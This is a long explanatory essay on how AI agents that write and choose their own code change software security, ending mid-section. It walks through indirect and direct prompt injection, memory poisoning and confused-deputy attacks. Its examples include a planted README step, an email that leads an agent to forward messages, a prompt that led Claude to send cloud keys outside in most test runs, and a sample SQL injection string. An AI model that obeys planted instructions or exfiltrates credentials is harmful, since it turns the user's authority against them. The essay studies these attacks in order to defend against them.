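# Agents That Choose Their Own Code at Runtime, and What This Changes in Software Security

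## What does ordinary software security assume about the code that runs?

An AI agent is a system in which a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text) chooses an action. Ordinary software carries out the action, the model reads the result and chooses the next action, and this repeats until the task is complete. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code work this way on programmers' computers, where they open files, run commands and write new programs. Other agents handle email, browse the web or query company databases.

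Developers choose the code of most software before it runs. The developers of a payroll application, for example, write, review, test and release its code, and a customer's copy then runs that same code every month. The data determine which instructions run on a given day, but the developers chose every path in advance and could have inspected it. We call this developer-selected code. Runtime-selected code is the commands, tool calls, packages and programs that an agent picks or writes during a task. Software security practices developed mostly around developer-selected code, and they rely on some assumptions that people seldom had reason to state.

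### Programs, processes and authority

A program is a set of instructions in a file, and a process is a running program. To start a process, the operating system copies the instructions into memory, sets aside working space and records which user account started the program. One program can run as several processes at once, for instance when two people on a server open the same editor, and those processes can be allowed to do different things.

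A program's authority is everything it may read, change or send while it runs. A process usually takes its authority from the account that started it. If an accountant opens a text editor to correct a letter, the editor can also open her tax returns and the key file that logs her in to the company's server. Such authority is called ambient because a program gets it from where it runs or which account it runs under, without requesting it. On a server, the account often belongs to no person, and every process under a service account with access to the customer database has that access too. Under the rule of least privilege, a program should get only the authority its task needs. By that standard, the editor has far too much, and so do most programs on a desktop computer.

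According to *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), written on behalf of the AI company Perplexity, desktop systems trust installed programs and guard mainly against hostile data, typically from the internet. They also give human users broad privileges, which in principle allow a good deal of harm. This has been tolerable because most users act in good faith, audits and real-world consequences deter many of the others, and people act relatively slowly. Phones started from a different assumption, that owners install apps from developers they may know nothing about. Android and iOS therefore confine each app in a sandbox, which enforces limits on the files, processes and network it can reach, and grant further access through permissions.

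The operating system applies these limits to whole processes, so they do little to separate pieces of code running in the same process. Li and colleagues give the example of OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant whose plugins run in the same process as its central gateway. Each plugin therefore has all of the gateway's privileges, whatever the plugin is for.

### Attackers, and where to expect them

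Nobody can secure a system against everything, so designers begin with a threat model. Rescorla, in *SSL and TLS*, a book on the encryption that protects web traffic, defines this as a description of the resources an attacker has and the attacks to expect. He imagines someone who thinks only of burglars and keeps papers in an unbreakable safe. A hidden camera in the office still captures the papers whenever the owner takes them out to use them.

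A threat model also puts some dangers out of scope. *RFC 3552 additions* (Arkko and Farrell, 2020) quotes the usual threat model for internet protocols and suggests changes to it. That model assumes that the attacker has nearly complete control of the network between two computers, but that nobody has compromised the computers themselves. It excludes compromised computers because protecting against them is "extraordinarily difficult", although a good protocol can limit the damage. Brown CSCI 1660's *Threat Model*, from a university course on computer security, similarly rules out an adversary who can modify the code on a legitimate user's machine. In both cases, the designer assumes that the right code is running on the endpoints and considers what an outsider could do to it.

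The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines a system's *attack surface* as every point on its boundary where an attacker can try to enter, cause an effect or extract data. For an online shop, these points include the search box, the login form, the page for uploading photographs and the connection to the payment company. The shop's developers can in principle list every entry point, because each one exists only where some piece of code opens it. In practice they forget some, and old test pages often turn up on live servers.

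A program also has trust boundaries behind its entry points, where it must check data or requests before relying on them. MITRE's *CWE-501*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, describes a trust boundary as a line drawn through a program, with untrusted data on one side and data presumed trustworthy on the other. Validation code lets data cross safely. In the entry's example of a violation, a web application copies a username from an incoming request into its session record before checking that the user has logged in. Code elsewhere in the application may later read the name and treat it as verified. The mistake is easy to make, but it is visible in a few lines of source code.

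### The checks before release

Most work on secure development aims to find such mistakes early. *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.2*, a NIST draft by Booth, Ogata and colleagues (2025), sorts the recommended practices into four groups: preparing an organisation's people and processes, protecting its software from tampering, producing releases with few vulnerabilities, and responding to the vulnerabilities that remain. It generally recommends dealing with security as early as possible, since the same level of protection usually takes less effort then. In practice, much of this work consists of five checks.

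In code review, a second developer reads a change before the team adds it to the product. The review depends on the developer reading the same code that will run and knowing what the program is supposed to do. It also takes hours or days, which a team can spare when the code will then run unchanged for months.

Testing a program means running it on chosen inputs and comparing the results with correct answers known in advance. Tests cover only the cases somebody thought to try, so they are most useful when the program in use is the same one that passed them and receives similar inputs.

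Static analysis examines code without executing it. According to MITRE, a tool typically builds a model of how data and control move through the program, then searches for risky paths from "sources", where input comes in, to "sinks", where data reaches the operating system or another component. For the username in the session record, the path would start at the web request. The tool needs the code at both ends of the path. If a program downloads part of itself while running, or assembles a command out of text, the tool must approximate what follows or stop there.

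Signing protects the finished file on its way to the customer. The developer computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the file, and signs it with a secret key. The customer's computer recomputes the hash and checks the signature with the matching public key. If even one byte has changed, the check fails. A valid signature shows only that someone with the secret key signed the file. The code may still be bad, and anyone who steals the key can sign malware.

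The last of the five deals with dependencies, the packages of other people's code that nearly every program includes. Developers record the exact release of each package, often with its hash, so that later builds use the same code they tested. This also keeps known flaws in the program until somebody updates the package. The method requires a complete list of packages before the build starts. Booth and colleagues suggest asking suppliers for a way to verify each component's integrity and for provenance data, a record of where the component came from and who changed it.

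All five need code that already exists. Nobody can review or sign a script before it is written, or list the packages it will import. Most of the advice in the NIST draft has much the same requirement, because it applies to a release, a fixed body of code that people can examine and archive.

There have always been exceptions, such as web browsers, which run scripts from sites their makers have never heard of. Browser makers contain these scripts with sandboxes and the same-origin policy, a rule that stops a script from one site reading another site's data. But developers chose the code that enforces these limits, and they reviewed and tested it like the rest of the browser. A developer also normally wrote each script before the user visited the site.

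### The agent loop

In January 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, asked industry and researchers how to secure agents. CAISI's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) defines an AI agent system as at least one generative AI model together with "scaffolding software" that gives the model tools for "a range of discretionary actions". The request covers systems whose actions can make lasting changes outside themselves, but not ordinary chatbots. CAISI set aside the risks that agents share with all software, such as faulty login checks or errors in handling memory, and asked about the risks that come from having a model inside.

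The scaffolding software is more commonly called the harness. *Inference after coding agents* (2026), a paper on statistical work with agents, describes the usual arrangement, in which the model runs on a provider's server in a data centre and the harness runs in a separate computing environment. The harness carries out the model's requests within the permissions that the user has granted. On a programmer's laptop, the model produces text and the harness acts on it, so the model never touches a file directly.

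A tool is an operation that the harness offers, such as reading a file, running a command or calling a web service. The context is all the text the model reads when choosing the next action: the developers' standing instructions, the tool descriptions, the user's request and the record of everything so far. Models keep no memory between calls to the model, so the harness has to supply the relevant history each time.

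*Coding or Cheating?* (2026) describes the loop as a short algorithm. The harness sends the model a set of tools, T, and a history, H, which at first contains only the task. It then adds the model's response, r = LLM(T, H), to H. If r contains no request for a tool, it is the final answer and the loop ends. Otherwise the harness runs the requested tools, appends their output to H and queries the model again. Each choice therefore depends on the output of earlier tools, so a sentence in a web page or file that a tool reads can influence which command runs next.

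Suppose a shopkeeper asks an agent which of last month's invoices are still unpaid. In the first pass, the model outputs a command to list the invoice folder. The harness runs it and adds the listing, which shows 214 invoices and a spreadsheet of payments, to the context. In the second pass, the model writes a twelve-line Python script that matches invoice numbers against payments. The harness runs the script and adds the nine invoice numbers without a payment to the context. In the third pass, the model calls no tool and replies with the nine invoices. The whole exchange might take half a minute. The script did not exist when the shopkeeper typed the question, and unless the harness restricted it further, it ran with the permissions of the shopkeeper's account.

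The harness, by contrast, is developer-selected code, like the payroll application. Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Engineering*, read the source code of eleven harnesses and found variations of the same basic loop in all of them. Mini-SWE-Agent, a research system, has roughly 100 lines of Python and gives the model a single tool, a command line, whereas Codex has about 1.1 million lines of Rust. Most of the code in the large systems handles things like safety controls, user interfaces and extensions, which have little to do with completing tasks.

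A small harness can pass all the traditional checks. Valente (2026), in *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents*, built one called Ark for teaching and research. Its loop takes 18 lines and the whole program 1,471. It has two outside dependencies, and its 50 unit tests exercise every line of the main source code. Codex wrote nearly all of Ark, but Valente reviewed its output before adding it to the project, so Ark is still developer-selected code. Code is developer-selected if somebody could inspect it before release, whether a person or a model wrote it.

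How much such an inspection reveals depends on the tools. Ark's model can list files, read a file, search for text, run the project's tests, or finish by proposing a change. A reviewer who reads the source knows that the model cannot request any other operation. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) outlines Codex's shell tool, which takes a command, a working directory and a time limit, runs the command and returns the output. Codex is open source, so anyone can study the code that starts the command, but the command itself is not in that code because the model supplies it during the task.

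## What exactly changes when an agent chooses the code?

Suppose a developer writes a program of about sixty lines to report a wholesaler's monthly sales by region. On the first of each month, the program opens the orders database, selects the previous month's orders, adds up the amounts for each region, puts the totals in a spreadsheet and emails it to the sales director. Call the program P and the orders x, so one run is P(x). The orders differ every month, and the path through the code may differ too. P prints a zero for a region without orders and stops with an error if an order has no region. The developer wrote both branches before either case came up.

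*Agentic Software* (2026) defines traditional software as software whose decision rules all exist before it receives any input. The definition also requires that human engineers wrote the rules, which would wrongly exclude Ark.

Now a manager at the same company gives the job to an agent by typing one sentence. The agent works under the manager's account and has a shell, a program that runs typed commands. The model requests a listing of the shared sales folder, which contains an export of the orders and a note. It then requests the note. According to the note, the warehouse has recorded returned goods in a separate file since March, so the model writes a script that subtracts the returns. The script fails on an oddly formatted date, so the model writes another, which works. It then writes a command that emails the result. Next month the folder will contain different files, and the model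 may write a quite different script.

### The distinction in symbols

Write M for the model, cₜ for the context at step t, aₜ for the action (a tool call, a command or a whole program) and oₜ for its output. One pass of the agent loop is then:

aₜ ~ M(cₜ)

cₜ₊₁ = cₜ + (aₜ, oₜ)

The sign ~ means that the model draws the action from a probability distribution, so the same context can lead to different actions. In the example, the text of the note is o₂, which becomes part of c₃ and causes the script a₃ to subtract the returns. The person who wrote the note therefore helped to choose the code, perhaps without knowing that the agent existed.

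An agent is a fixed program too. The harness is one file, the model's parameters are another, and the manager's request and the shared folder are a very large input x. But even a careful review of the harness can't reveal what the agent will do, just as a careful review of the Python interpreter, the program that runs Python scripts, can't reveal what next month's scripts will do. Some companies publish their models' parameters, so a reviewer could inspect those as well, but they are billions of numbers, and nobody can work out from them which command the model will produce in a given context without running it.

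The authority granted to the agent still limits in advance what it can do. Let G be everything that the manager's account and the harness permit. Whatever the model produces, the effects stay inside G. P also stays within its account's authority, but it uses only a tiny part of it. If P also runs under the manager's account, it has permission to open the payroll folder or send mail to anyone, but it never does either because it contains no code to do so. The agent might do either. Authority that a fixed program leaves unused matters mainly if an attacker takes over the program, whereas an agent could use any of its authority during ordinary work.

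Some designs for securing agents start from this point. *ClawLess* (2026), an isolation framework, assumes that the agent may be adversarial and enforces its policies regardless of the agent's internal design. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers at Google, Nvidia and several universities, treats the model as an untrusted component and makes no assumptions about its behaviour. Such a limit is only as reliable as the software that enforces it, and G includes any access that someone granted by mistake.

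### What a reviewer could know in advance

Suppose a reviewer has read all of P, and has also read the agent's harness from beginning to end.

| Question | Fixed program | Agent with a shell |
|---|---|---|
| Which data will it read? | The orders table, which the query names | Anything the manager's account can read |
| How will it calculate the totals? | By the formula in the source code | Unknown, because the script does not exist yet |
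| Which other programs will it start? | None | Any program on the computer, or one the model writes |
| Where will it send the report? | To the address in the settings | Probably to the director, but possibly to any address |
| What will it do with a bad record? | Stop with an error | Repair it, skip it, guess or stop |
| How long can it run? | About as long as it did in testing | Up to the harness's limit, if there is one |

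Reading the harness is still useful because it shows which tools exist and what limits apply. *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (2025) scores agents by inspecting such settings in their code. For applications built with AutoGen, a framework for making agents, the settings include whether the agent can execute code, whether that code runs in a container, how many replies the agent may produce in a row without human input, and whether the application keeps logs. These settings show how much freedom an agent has but give little indication of how it will use that freedom.

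### Five degrees of choice

In many systems, the model decides less than it does in the manager's agent. A developer could build the sales report in five ways, each giving the model a different degree of choice.

When the model has the least choice, it only fills in arguments, the values that a fixed workflow needs. The manager types "last month, northern region only", the model turns this into a month and a region, and the developer's code does everything else in the usual order. A reviewer knows every operation beforehand and can add a check that the region is one of the company's six. Arguments can still matter a good deal, because if the model also fills in the email address, it determines who receives the sales figures.

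A model can also pick among fixed tools. For example, it reads the request and picks the sales, stock or returns report, and the harness runs that one and stops. Developers can test all three reports.

Security review gets harder when the model can call tools in any order until the task is complete. A reviewer can still read each tool, but the model chooses how to combine them. A tool that reads company files and a tool that sends email may each be reasonable, but an agent with both can send the payroll to a stranger. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* (December 2024) draws its main distinction between workflows, in which models and tools follow predefined code paths, and agents, in which the model directs the process and its own use of tools. The glossary of *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) likewise distinguishes an agent from a workflow by the agent's loop of gathering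 context, acting and observing the outcome.

An agent with a shell or an interpreter can write and run new code, as the manager's agent did, so the operations themselves, and not just their order, are unknown in advance. If the agent is also allowed to add tools or packages, it might install a charting package from a public registry to illustrate the report. It would then run code that neither the company's developers nor the model wrote.

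*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) presents a similar scale, with a line of sample code for each level. It begins with a model whose output the program only prints, continues through routers, tool calls and multi-step agents, and ends with a "fully autonomous agent" that creates and executes new code. On this scale, people decide which functions a multi-step agent has, and the system decides which to use, when and how. At the top level, people control nothing. Mitchell and colleagues oppose building systems that write and run their own code "beyond predefined constraints". Coding agents now routinely write and run code, usually under some constraint such as a sandbox or a permission prompt, so whether they are the kind of system the paper opposes depends on how well those constraints hold.

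The number of tools is a poor guide to how much choice an agent has. Mini-SWE-Agent's single command line lets the model write programs and install packages, while Ark's five tools allow neither. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) separates narrow tools, such as one that only transfers a cryptocurrency, from general ones that control a web browser or run arbitrary code. Stein, of the UK AI Security Institute, collected 177,436 publicly available agent tools and estimated their use from download counts, which were available for about a quarter of them. Tools that change something outside the agent, such as files or bank balances, rose from 27% of estimated use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026, driven by general tools for operating a browser or a computer. The download counts may include tools that no agent ever called.

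How much a model may choose is also separate from how closely people supervise it. Amazon Web Services' *The Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix* uses "agency" for the actions a system is permitted to take and "autonomy" for how freely it acts without a person. Its example is an assistant that schedules meetings. The most restricted version only suggests a free time. Later versions can book a time that the user has approved, then book without asking, and finally start on their own when the summary of an earlier meeting mentions a follow-up. Even the last version might have just two tools, one to read calendars and one to book. A coding agent that asks before every command is much less autonomous, yet it can propose any program.

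### How large is the range of possible runs?

An agent that has ten tools and takes 20 steps can call the tools in 10²⁰ different sequences, even ignoring the arguments it passes to them. At a million sequences a second, a computer would need about three million years to check them all. Runs of this length are ordinary. According to *Aegis OS* (2026), a coding agent typically performs 13 to 18 operations that change something in a 30-step task. The count is almost meaningless if one of the tools is a shell, because a shell accepts any string of characters. There are more than 10¹⁹⁷ strings of 100 printable characters. Nearly all of them produce an error message, but the rest include every program that fits in 100 characters.

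A large number of possible paths does not by itself distinguish agents from ordinary software. A program with 67 independent yes-or-no branches also has more than 10²⁰ possible paths, and a few hundred lines of code can easily contain that many branches. Instead of checking each path, reviewers read the 67 conditions that determine which branches the program takes. They can often establish something about all the paths at once, for example that none of them writes to the database. An agent chooses its actions without written conditions that a reviewer could read. A reviewer can still establish that the agent never writes to the database if none of its ten tools can do so, which is a strong argument for narrow tools. The reviewer cannot establish this if one of the tools is a shell on an account with write access to the database.

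In practice, models use very few of the possible sequences. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) gave six models 19 office tasks, such as looking up a contact or scheduling a meeting, and ran each task ten times per model, for 1,140 runs. The ten simulated tools always returned the same output for the same input, so any variation came from the models. Yagubyan measured how similar two tool sequences were by counting the edits needed to turn one into the other, relative to the length of the longer one. On a scale where 1 means identical, the tool sequences averaged 0.87 and the arguments 0.69. For vague requests, the averages fell to 0.79 and 0.52. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) ran four models on 200 questions, for 8,000 runs in total, and found 2.3 to 4.2 distinct action sequences per ten runs on the same input.

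Someone who had watched the sales agent for half a year could therefore guess next month's tools fairly well and their arguments less well, which would help in spotting an odd run. This predictability is weak evidence about security, because neither study set out to test an attacker who tries to change what the agent does, and an attacker needs only one unusual sequence. Yagubyan's tasks were also short, and the models date from 2024 and 2025. Differences in arguments had little effect on whether a task succeeded, partly because many were equivalent, such as "Alice" and "alice", but two different recipients for the payroll file would not be equivalent.

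### Older cases near the line

Software has long run code that its developers never saw. Many programming languages have a function, often called eval, that runs a piece of text as a program. The source code of a program that uses eval, like that of an agent's harness, does not contain everything the program will execute. Normally, however, the developer's own code assembles the text by rules that a reviewer can trace. Security reviewers report a serious flaw if unchecked text from the internet can reach eval. An agent with an interpreter does something close to this by design, with a model between the incoming text and the code that runs.

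A web browser also runs scripts that its makers have never seen, and a page can load more of them while it is open. The website's owner, not the browser, chooses these scripts. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out that a browser can usually identify where a script came from, because it loaded the script from an explicit address over an encrypted connection. Browsers can then restrict which addresses may supply scripts and confine embedded content. An agent often has no reliable record of who wrote the instruction it is about to follow.

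Plug-ins arrive after their host program is released, and some run with all of that program's authority. But a person decided to install the plug-in, and its developer had finished writing it by then, so a reviewer can examine that version. In comments sent to NIST, Anthropic (2026) notes that this is true of tools installed locally, whereas the operator of a remotely hosted tool can change it after the user has approved it. Similarly, the developer of an Android app built for a fixed set of tasks requests permissions for those tasks, and the user can judge them at installation. With agents, as *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* puts it, "there is no app developer and there is no app", only a request in ordinary language that may change during the task.

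Spreadsheet macros are small programs stored inside a document. An accountant who opens a stranger's workbook and enables its macros runs the stranger's code with her own authority, so a file that looks like data can cause actions, as the warehouse note did. But the macro's code is already written when she opens the workbook, so somebody can read it before it runs, and the next person to open the workbook gets the same macro. The warehouse note, by contrast, contained no code, and the model wrote code because of it.

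An agent most closely resembles a person working at a terminal. A system administrator reads the output of one command before typing the next, writes scripts on the spot and can do anything her account permits. Most organisations limit her account, keep logs and rely on her judgement rather than review her commands beforehand. Programmers work similarly when they build up a program line by line at an interactive prompt. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* observes that such prompts have few protections of their own and rely on the operating system's permissions, a gap that agents inherit.

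This arrangement is tolerable with people partly for reasons that don't apply to agents. AWS's *Four security principles for agentic AI systems* notes that people pause or ask a colleague when something looks unusual, while an agent may miss an ambiguity that any employee would notice and complete the wrong action before anyone can step in. Different administrators also make different mistakes, but many agents run on the same few models, and Stein warns that a failure in a widely used model spreads to every agent built on it.

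### Is determinism the difference?

Companies that build agents describe the change in different ways. AWS writes that traditional software "executes deterministic instructions", while agents use language models to plan and carry out sequences of actions. Li and colleagues, writing for Perplexity, emphasise that an agent constructs its workflow as it runs, so the order of operations depends on text that nobody knows in advance. They add that the model's logic is "inherently non-deterministic" and more opaque than conventional code. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* contrasts "predetermined code paths" with actions that the agent generates from its context and goals. For example, if a project's README file contains odd instructions, Claude Code might act on them in ways its operator did not anticipate.

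In its comments to NIST, Anthropic also argues that ordinary software "does not pursue objectives". A chess program arguably does, but it can act on its objective only by returning a legal move. Of these descriptions, Li and colleagues' point about unknown text is closest to the formal distinction, because it identifies what a reviewer lacks.

Discussions of how agents differ from traditional software very often mention determinism, meaning that the same input always gives the same output. Wallsten and Oh Lam (2026), in *Securing AI Agent Systems*, read more than 80 responses to CAISI's request for information and found that many treated agents as a separate category because they combine non-deterministic reasoning with delegated authority, lasting memory and fast independent action. The trade group CCIA (2026) lists non-deterministic reasoning among the risks that set agents apart from traditional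 software. Hayum, Egan and Withers (2026), in *Recommendations for Securing and Promoting AI Agents*, contrast the predictable, reproducible output of traditional software with the probabilistic output of agents.

Unpredictability does not explain the basic difference. Suppose the developer changes P so that each month it also picks twenty orders at random for an auditor to check. A run is now P(x, r), where r stands for the random numbers, and nobody can predict which orders the auditor will get. The program is as easy to review as before, because a reviewer can confirm that for every possible r, it reads only the orders table and sends mail only to the director and the auditor.

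If the model instead always produces the single most probable action, the agent has no randomness, and aₜ = f(cₜ) for some fixed function f. The same folder then yields the same script every time. But if someone edits the note in the folder, the model may write a different script, and nobody will have reviewed that one either. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* also argues that deterministic inference can still produce prohibited actions when an attacker changes the input. Determinism might even help the attacker, who could test attacks on a private copy of the agent until one worked and then expect it to work again.

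Hayum and colleagues also give a better reason in their comparison: explicit logic defines what ordinary software does, while an agent's behaviour comes from billions of parameters that nobody can inspect in the same way. (They go too far in adding that developers can test traditional software exhaustively, since a function that adds two 64-bit numbers has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible inputs.) An AWS paper on multi-agent systems similarly describes static analysis tools as largely ineffective on a language model's reasoning, because the model works on natural language. Making the model deterministic would not help those tools.

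Randomness does make testing harder. AWS points out in a blog post that the same prompt can produce an acceptable response on one request and one that violates policy on the next. Suppose the sales agent sends the report to the wrong person once in a thousand runs. A developer who tests it 100 times has about a 90% chance of seeing no failure. If a large company then runs the agent 10,000 times, it should expect about ten failures. Investigators also have trouble reproducing such a failure, and they need many more runs to tell whether a fix worked. If the agent were deterministic, they could replay the failure exactly, provided they had kept the whole context, including the note's text at the time.

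## How can text that an agent reads decide which code runs?

The warehouse note was written in good faith, and it made the sales figures more accurate. An attacker who could put a file in the same folder might influence the agent's script the same way, but to do harm. Many older attacks on software also work by getting a program to treat data as instructions.

### Code and data in the same memory

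Operators programmed some of the earliest electronic computers by plugging in cables and turning switches, so the data could not alter the program. Nearly all later computers are stored-program machines, which keep instructions and data in the same memory. This makes software practical, because a compiler can write a program as data and the processor can then run it. But a byte in memory looks the same whether it belongs to a program or a photograph.

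Li and colleagues trace buffer overflows and code injection to this design. In a buffer overflow, a program sets aside, say, 64 bytes for a name and copies in a longer one without checking its length. The extra bytes overwrite neighbouring memory, which may hold the address where the program will continue. An attacker who chooses those bytes can send the processor to instructions hidden in the name. Modern processors can mark areas of memory as data only, which stops this version of the attack but not versions that reuse code already in the program.

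Databases have a similar problem with text. Suppose an online shop finds a customer's invoices by inserting the name typed on a web page into a query in SQL, the usual language for databases:

```
name  = "x' OR '1'='1"
query = "SELECT * FROM invoices WHERE customer = '" + name + "'"
```

The programmer meant the single quotation marks to enclose the name, but the one after the x ends the name early, so the database reads the rest as part of the condition. Since '1' always equals '1', the database returns every customer's invoices. This attack is called SQL injection. A customer named O'Brien would expose the same fault by accident, because the apostrophe would make the query invalid.

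Parameterised queries solve the problem. The programmer sends the database `SELECT * FROM invoices WHERE customer = ?` and supplies the name separately. The database works out the query's structure without the name, then uses the name only as a value to compare with the customer column. Here no customer has that name, so the query returns nothing. This works for every possible name, and a reviewer can confirm that the shop's code uses parameterised queries everywhere.

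Language models have no parser that settles the structure of their input before untrusted text arrives. A model receives one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) that contains the developers' instructions, the user's request and the results of every tool call. The harness can put markers around each part, and developers train models to distrust instructions inside tool results. Both measures help, but the markers are more tokens in the same sequence, and training only makes the model less likely to follow those instructions. Li and colleagues argue that ordinary text plays the role of code for a model because it influences which tools the model calls, and that "there is no binary distinction between code and data" at this level.

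Training a model to ignore every instruction in a file would not be enough either, because a programmer who asks an agent to set up a project usually wants it to follow the steps in the project's documentation. Parameterised queries also require the programmer to know the structure of the query in advance, whereas people often use an agent because they don't know the steps. Some designs recover part of the separation between instructions and data outside the model by labelling each piece of data with its source, a method called information-flow control.

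### A README that runs a command

In an indirect prompt injection, someone plants instructions in content that an agent reads during a task, such as a web page, an email, a calendar entry or a tool's output, so that the agent follows them. Anthropic describes an example in the system card, or report of test results, that it published with Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026. A user asks an agent only to summarize their inbox, but hidden text in an email leads the agent to forward the user's internal messages. The attacker doesn't have to choose a victim, because the same email can go to a thousand inboxes.

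Coding agents encounter such text in repositories, the folders where programmers keep and share projects. Most repositories have a README, a text file that explains what the project does and how to set it up. Suppose a developer wants to use an open-source library and asks her agent why one of its tests fails. The agent can run shell commands under her account. A stranger has added a sentence to the README that describes creating an empty file in the user's home folder as a routine set-up step for coding agents. The file would be harmless, but the developer didn't ask for it and doesn't want it.

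1. The stranger proposes the change, and the library's maintainers accept it. The sentence crosses the boundary between the public and the project. The maintainers examine code carefully, but this looks like a small improvement to the documentation.

2. The developer downloads the repository, and the sentence crosses from the internet to her computer. Her malware scanner finds nothing, because the README is plain text.

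3. The agent opens the README to learn how to run the tests, and the harness adds the text to the context. The sentence crosses from stored data into the material that determines the next action. An ordinary program could validate its input here, but no fixed rule separates a planted set-up step from a real one.

4. The model produces a command that creates the file, along with the commands that run the tests. The stranger's suggestion crosses into the developer's own requests, and the command contains no record of where the idea came from.

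5. The harness passes the command to the shell, unless a permission rule or the developer stops it. The command crosses from the model's output to the operating system, which checks whether the developer's account may create a file in her home folder. It may, so the file appears.

A command suggested by a README can do more damage when the agent's environment holds the keys to other services, as *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (Goel, 2026) describes. Any command the agent runs can read those keys, so the suggested command can send them to an attacker without exploiting a software flaw. Goel also tested an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5.1, with five tools including a shell and web requests. Without defences, the agent went beyond its task in nine of ten runs when files in the repository contained planted instructions. Ten runs of one scenario on a minimal agent show that such an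 attack can be easy, but they don't show how often it would work on a commercial product.

Such an attack may also leave little trace. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, when a poisoned tool result leads an agent to send data out, the log shows only a successful, authorised call. An investigator with the full context can look for the sentence that prompted the call, but must first know that something went wrong.

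### The confused deputy

Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes a compiler on a commercial time-sharing system, where many customers used one computer. The operators had given the compiler permission to write to a system directory so that it could store statistics there. The same directory held the company's billing records. Customers could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. The customer had no permission to change that file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the billing records.

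Hardy traced the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources, its own permissions and the customer's, with no way to specify which to use when it opened a file. He favoured capabilities as the remedy. A capability is a reference that both identifies a file and carries permission to use it, and no program can forge one. The customer would have had to supply a capability for the output file, and had none for the billing file.

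The README case is much like this. The stranger could not create a file on the developer's computer, but the agent could, and it used the developer's authority on the stranger's behalf. The operating system checked what her account was allowed to do and had no information about who wanted the file created. Systems with several agents can be even closer to Hardy's case. Li and colleagues describe an attacker manipulating an outer agent into instructing a more privileged inner agent, which then does something that neither the user nor the outer agent intended. They add that it is then hard to tell which component was responsible.

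Anthropic warns of a related problem with sub-agents, which handle part of a task for a main agent. A sub-agent can read a suspicious web page and return only the facts, which keeps the raw text away from the main agent. But if the main agent trusts that report more than it would the page, an instruction that gets into the report becomes more dangerous.

The analogy is limited because Hardy's compiler performed a fixed operation, and the customer controlled only the name of a file. Planted text can change which operation an agent performs, for example from running a test to creating a file or sending an email. The compiler could also identify the file name by its position in the customer's command, while an agent may mistake a stranger's sentence for part of what its user wants.

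Capabilities would therefore solve only part of the agent's problem. If the developer's agent held only a capability for the library's folder, it could not create a file in her home folder, but it could still delete the tests or add a flaw to the library, because its real task requires permission to change those files.

### When the user delivers the instructions

In a direct prompt injection, the attacker's instructions arrive in the user's message. Often the user is the attacker, as when someone tries to persuade a customer-service chatbot to break its rules. But an attacker can also trick an honest user into sending the instructions.

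In February 2026, Anthropic ran a controlled exercise on its own staff. A researcher emailed an employee a prompt to paste into Claude Code, in what looked like an ordinary request from a colleague. Most of the prompt read like routine instructions, but the set-up steps included reading the file that holds the user's login keys for Amazon's cloud services and sending its contents to an outside address. The employee ran the prompt. Anthropic then repeated it 25 times, and Claude sent the keys in 24 of those runs.

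The 96% figure shows how reliably this one prompt worked, not how often deceptive prompts work in general. Anthropic explains that its model-level defences compare the agent's actions with the user's intentions, so they detect nothing unusual when the user enters the instruction. It adds that a human contractor with the same script would have done the same, though some contractors might have asked why setting up a project required sending login keys to a stranger. The request was suspicious whoever typed it, so a model could in principle learn to stop and ask. Anthropic concludes that only limits on the agent's environment would have worked, such as keeping the key file out of reach or blocking the outgoing request.

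After the exercise, staff posted the working prompt in the company's Slack to discuss it. Someone then pointed out that some of the company's internal agents read Slack. The prompt, written for direct injection, could now reach those agents indirectly. Staff added a canary string to the thread, a distinctive piece of text that would show whether any agent had picked it up.

### Instructions that stay in an agent's memory

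The context is normally discarded when a session ends, but a planted instruction can survive in the notes that many agents save about a user's preferences, the documents they have read or the methods that worked. The harness loads these notes into the context at the start of a later session. Suppose the developer's agent records that the date library needs an empty file in the home folder. Even if the maintainers delete the instruction from the README the next day, the agent might still create the file months later.

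In memory poisoning, a planted instruction persists in something an agent reads in later sessions. Anthropic lists several places where this can happen, including a product's memory feature, the instruction files that Claude Code loads with a project, shared work folders and the saved state of scheduled agents. It expects the problem to grow as agents carry more context between sessions. An agent can also poison its memory without an attacker, by saving a mistaken inference and later treating it as settled.

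Scanning incoming text is a weak defence against this attack because, as Anthropic points out in its comments to NIST, a scanner may have cleared the text long before the agent acts on it. By then the instruction is one of the agent's own notes, and the action looks like normal reasoning from trusted information. Anthropic has since suggested that classifiers, models trained to recognise suspicious content, should check saved material when a session starts. A classifier would still have to distinguish a planted set-up step from a genuine one, with less information about the step's origin than was available when the agent first read it.

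Anthropic wrote in those March 2026 comments that it had learned of the threats it described, including this one, through research and simulated attacks rather than observed incidents. It thought most attackers still earned more from phishing and ransomware, but expected this to change as companies gave agents more access.

### How often do injections succeed?

Developers measure resistance by attacking their models and counting successes. On a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, Anthropic reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded roughly 0.1% of the time on a single attempt, and around 5–6% of the time after 100 adaptive attempts, in which the attacker learns from earlier failures. If every attempt were independent and had the same probability p of success, the chance of at least one success in n attempts would be:

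1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For p = 0.001 and n = 100, the formula gives about 9.5%, well above the reported figure. Rounding could explain some or all of the gap, because the formula would give 4.9% if the true rate for one attempt were 0.05%, and 13.9% if it were 0.15%.

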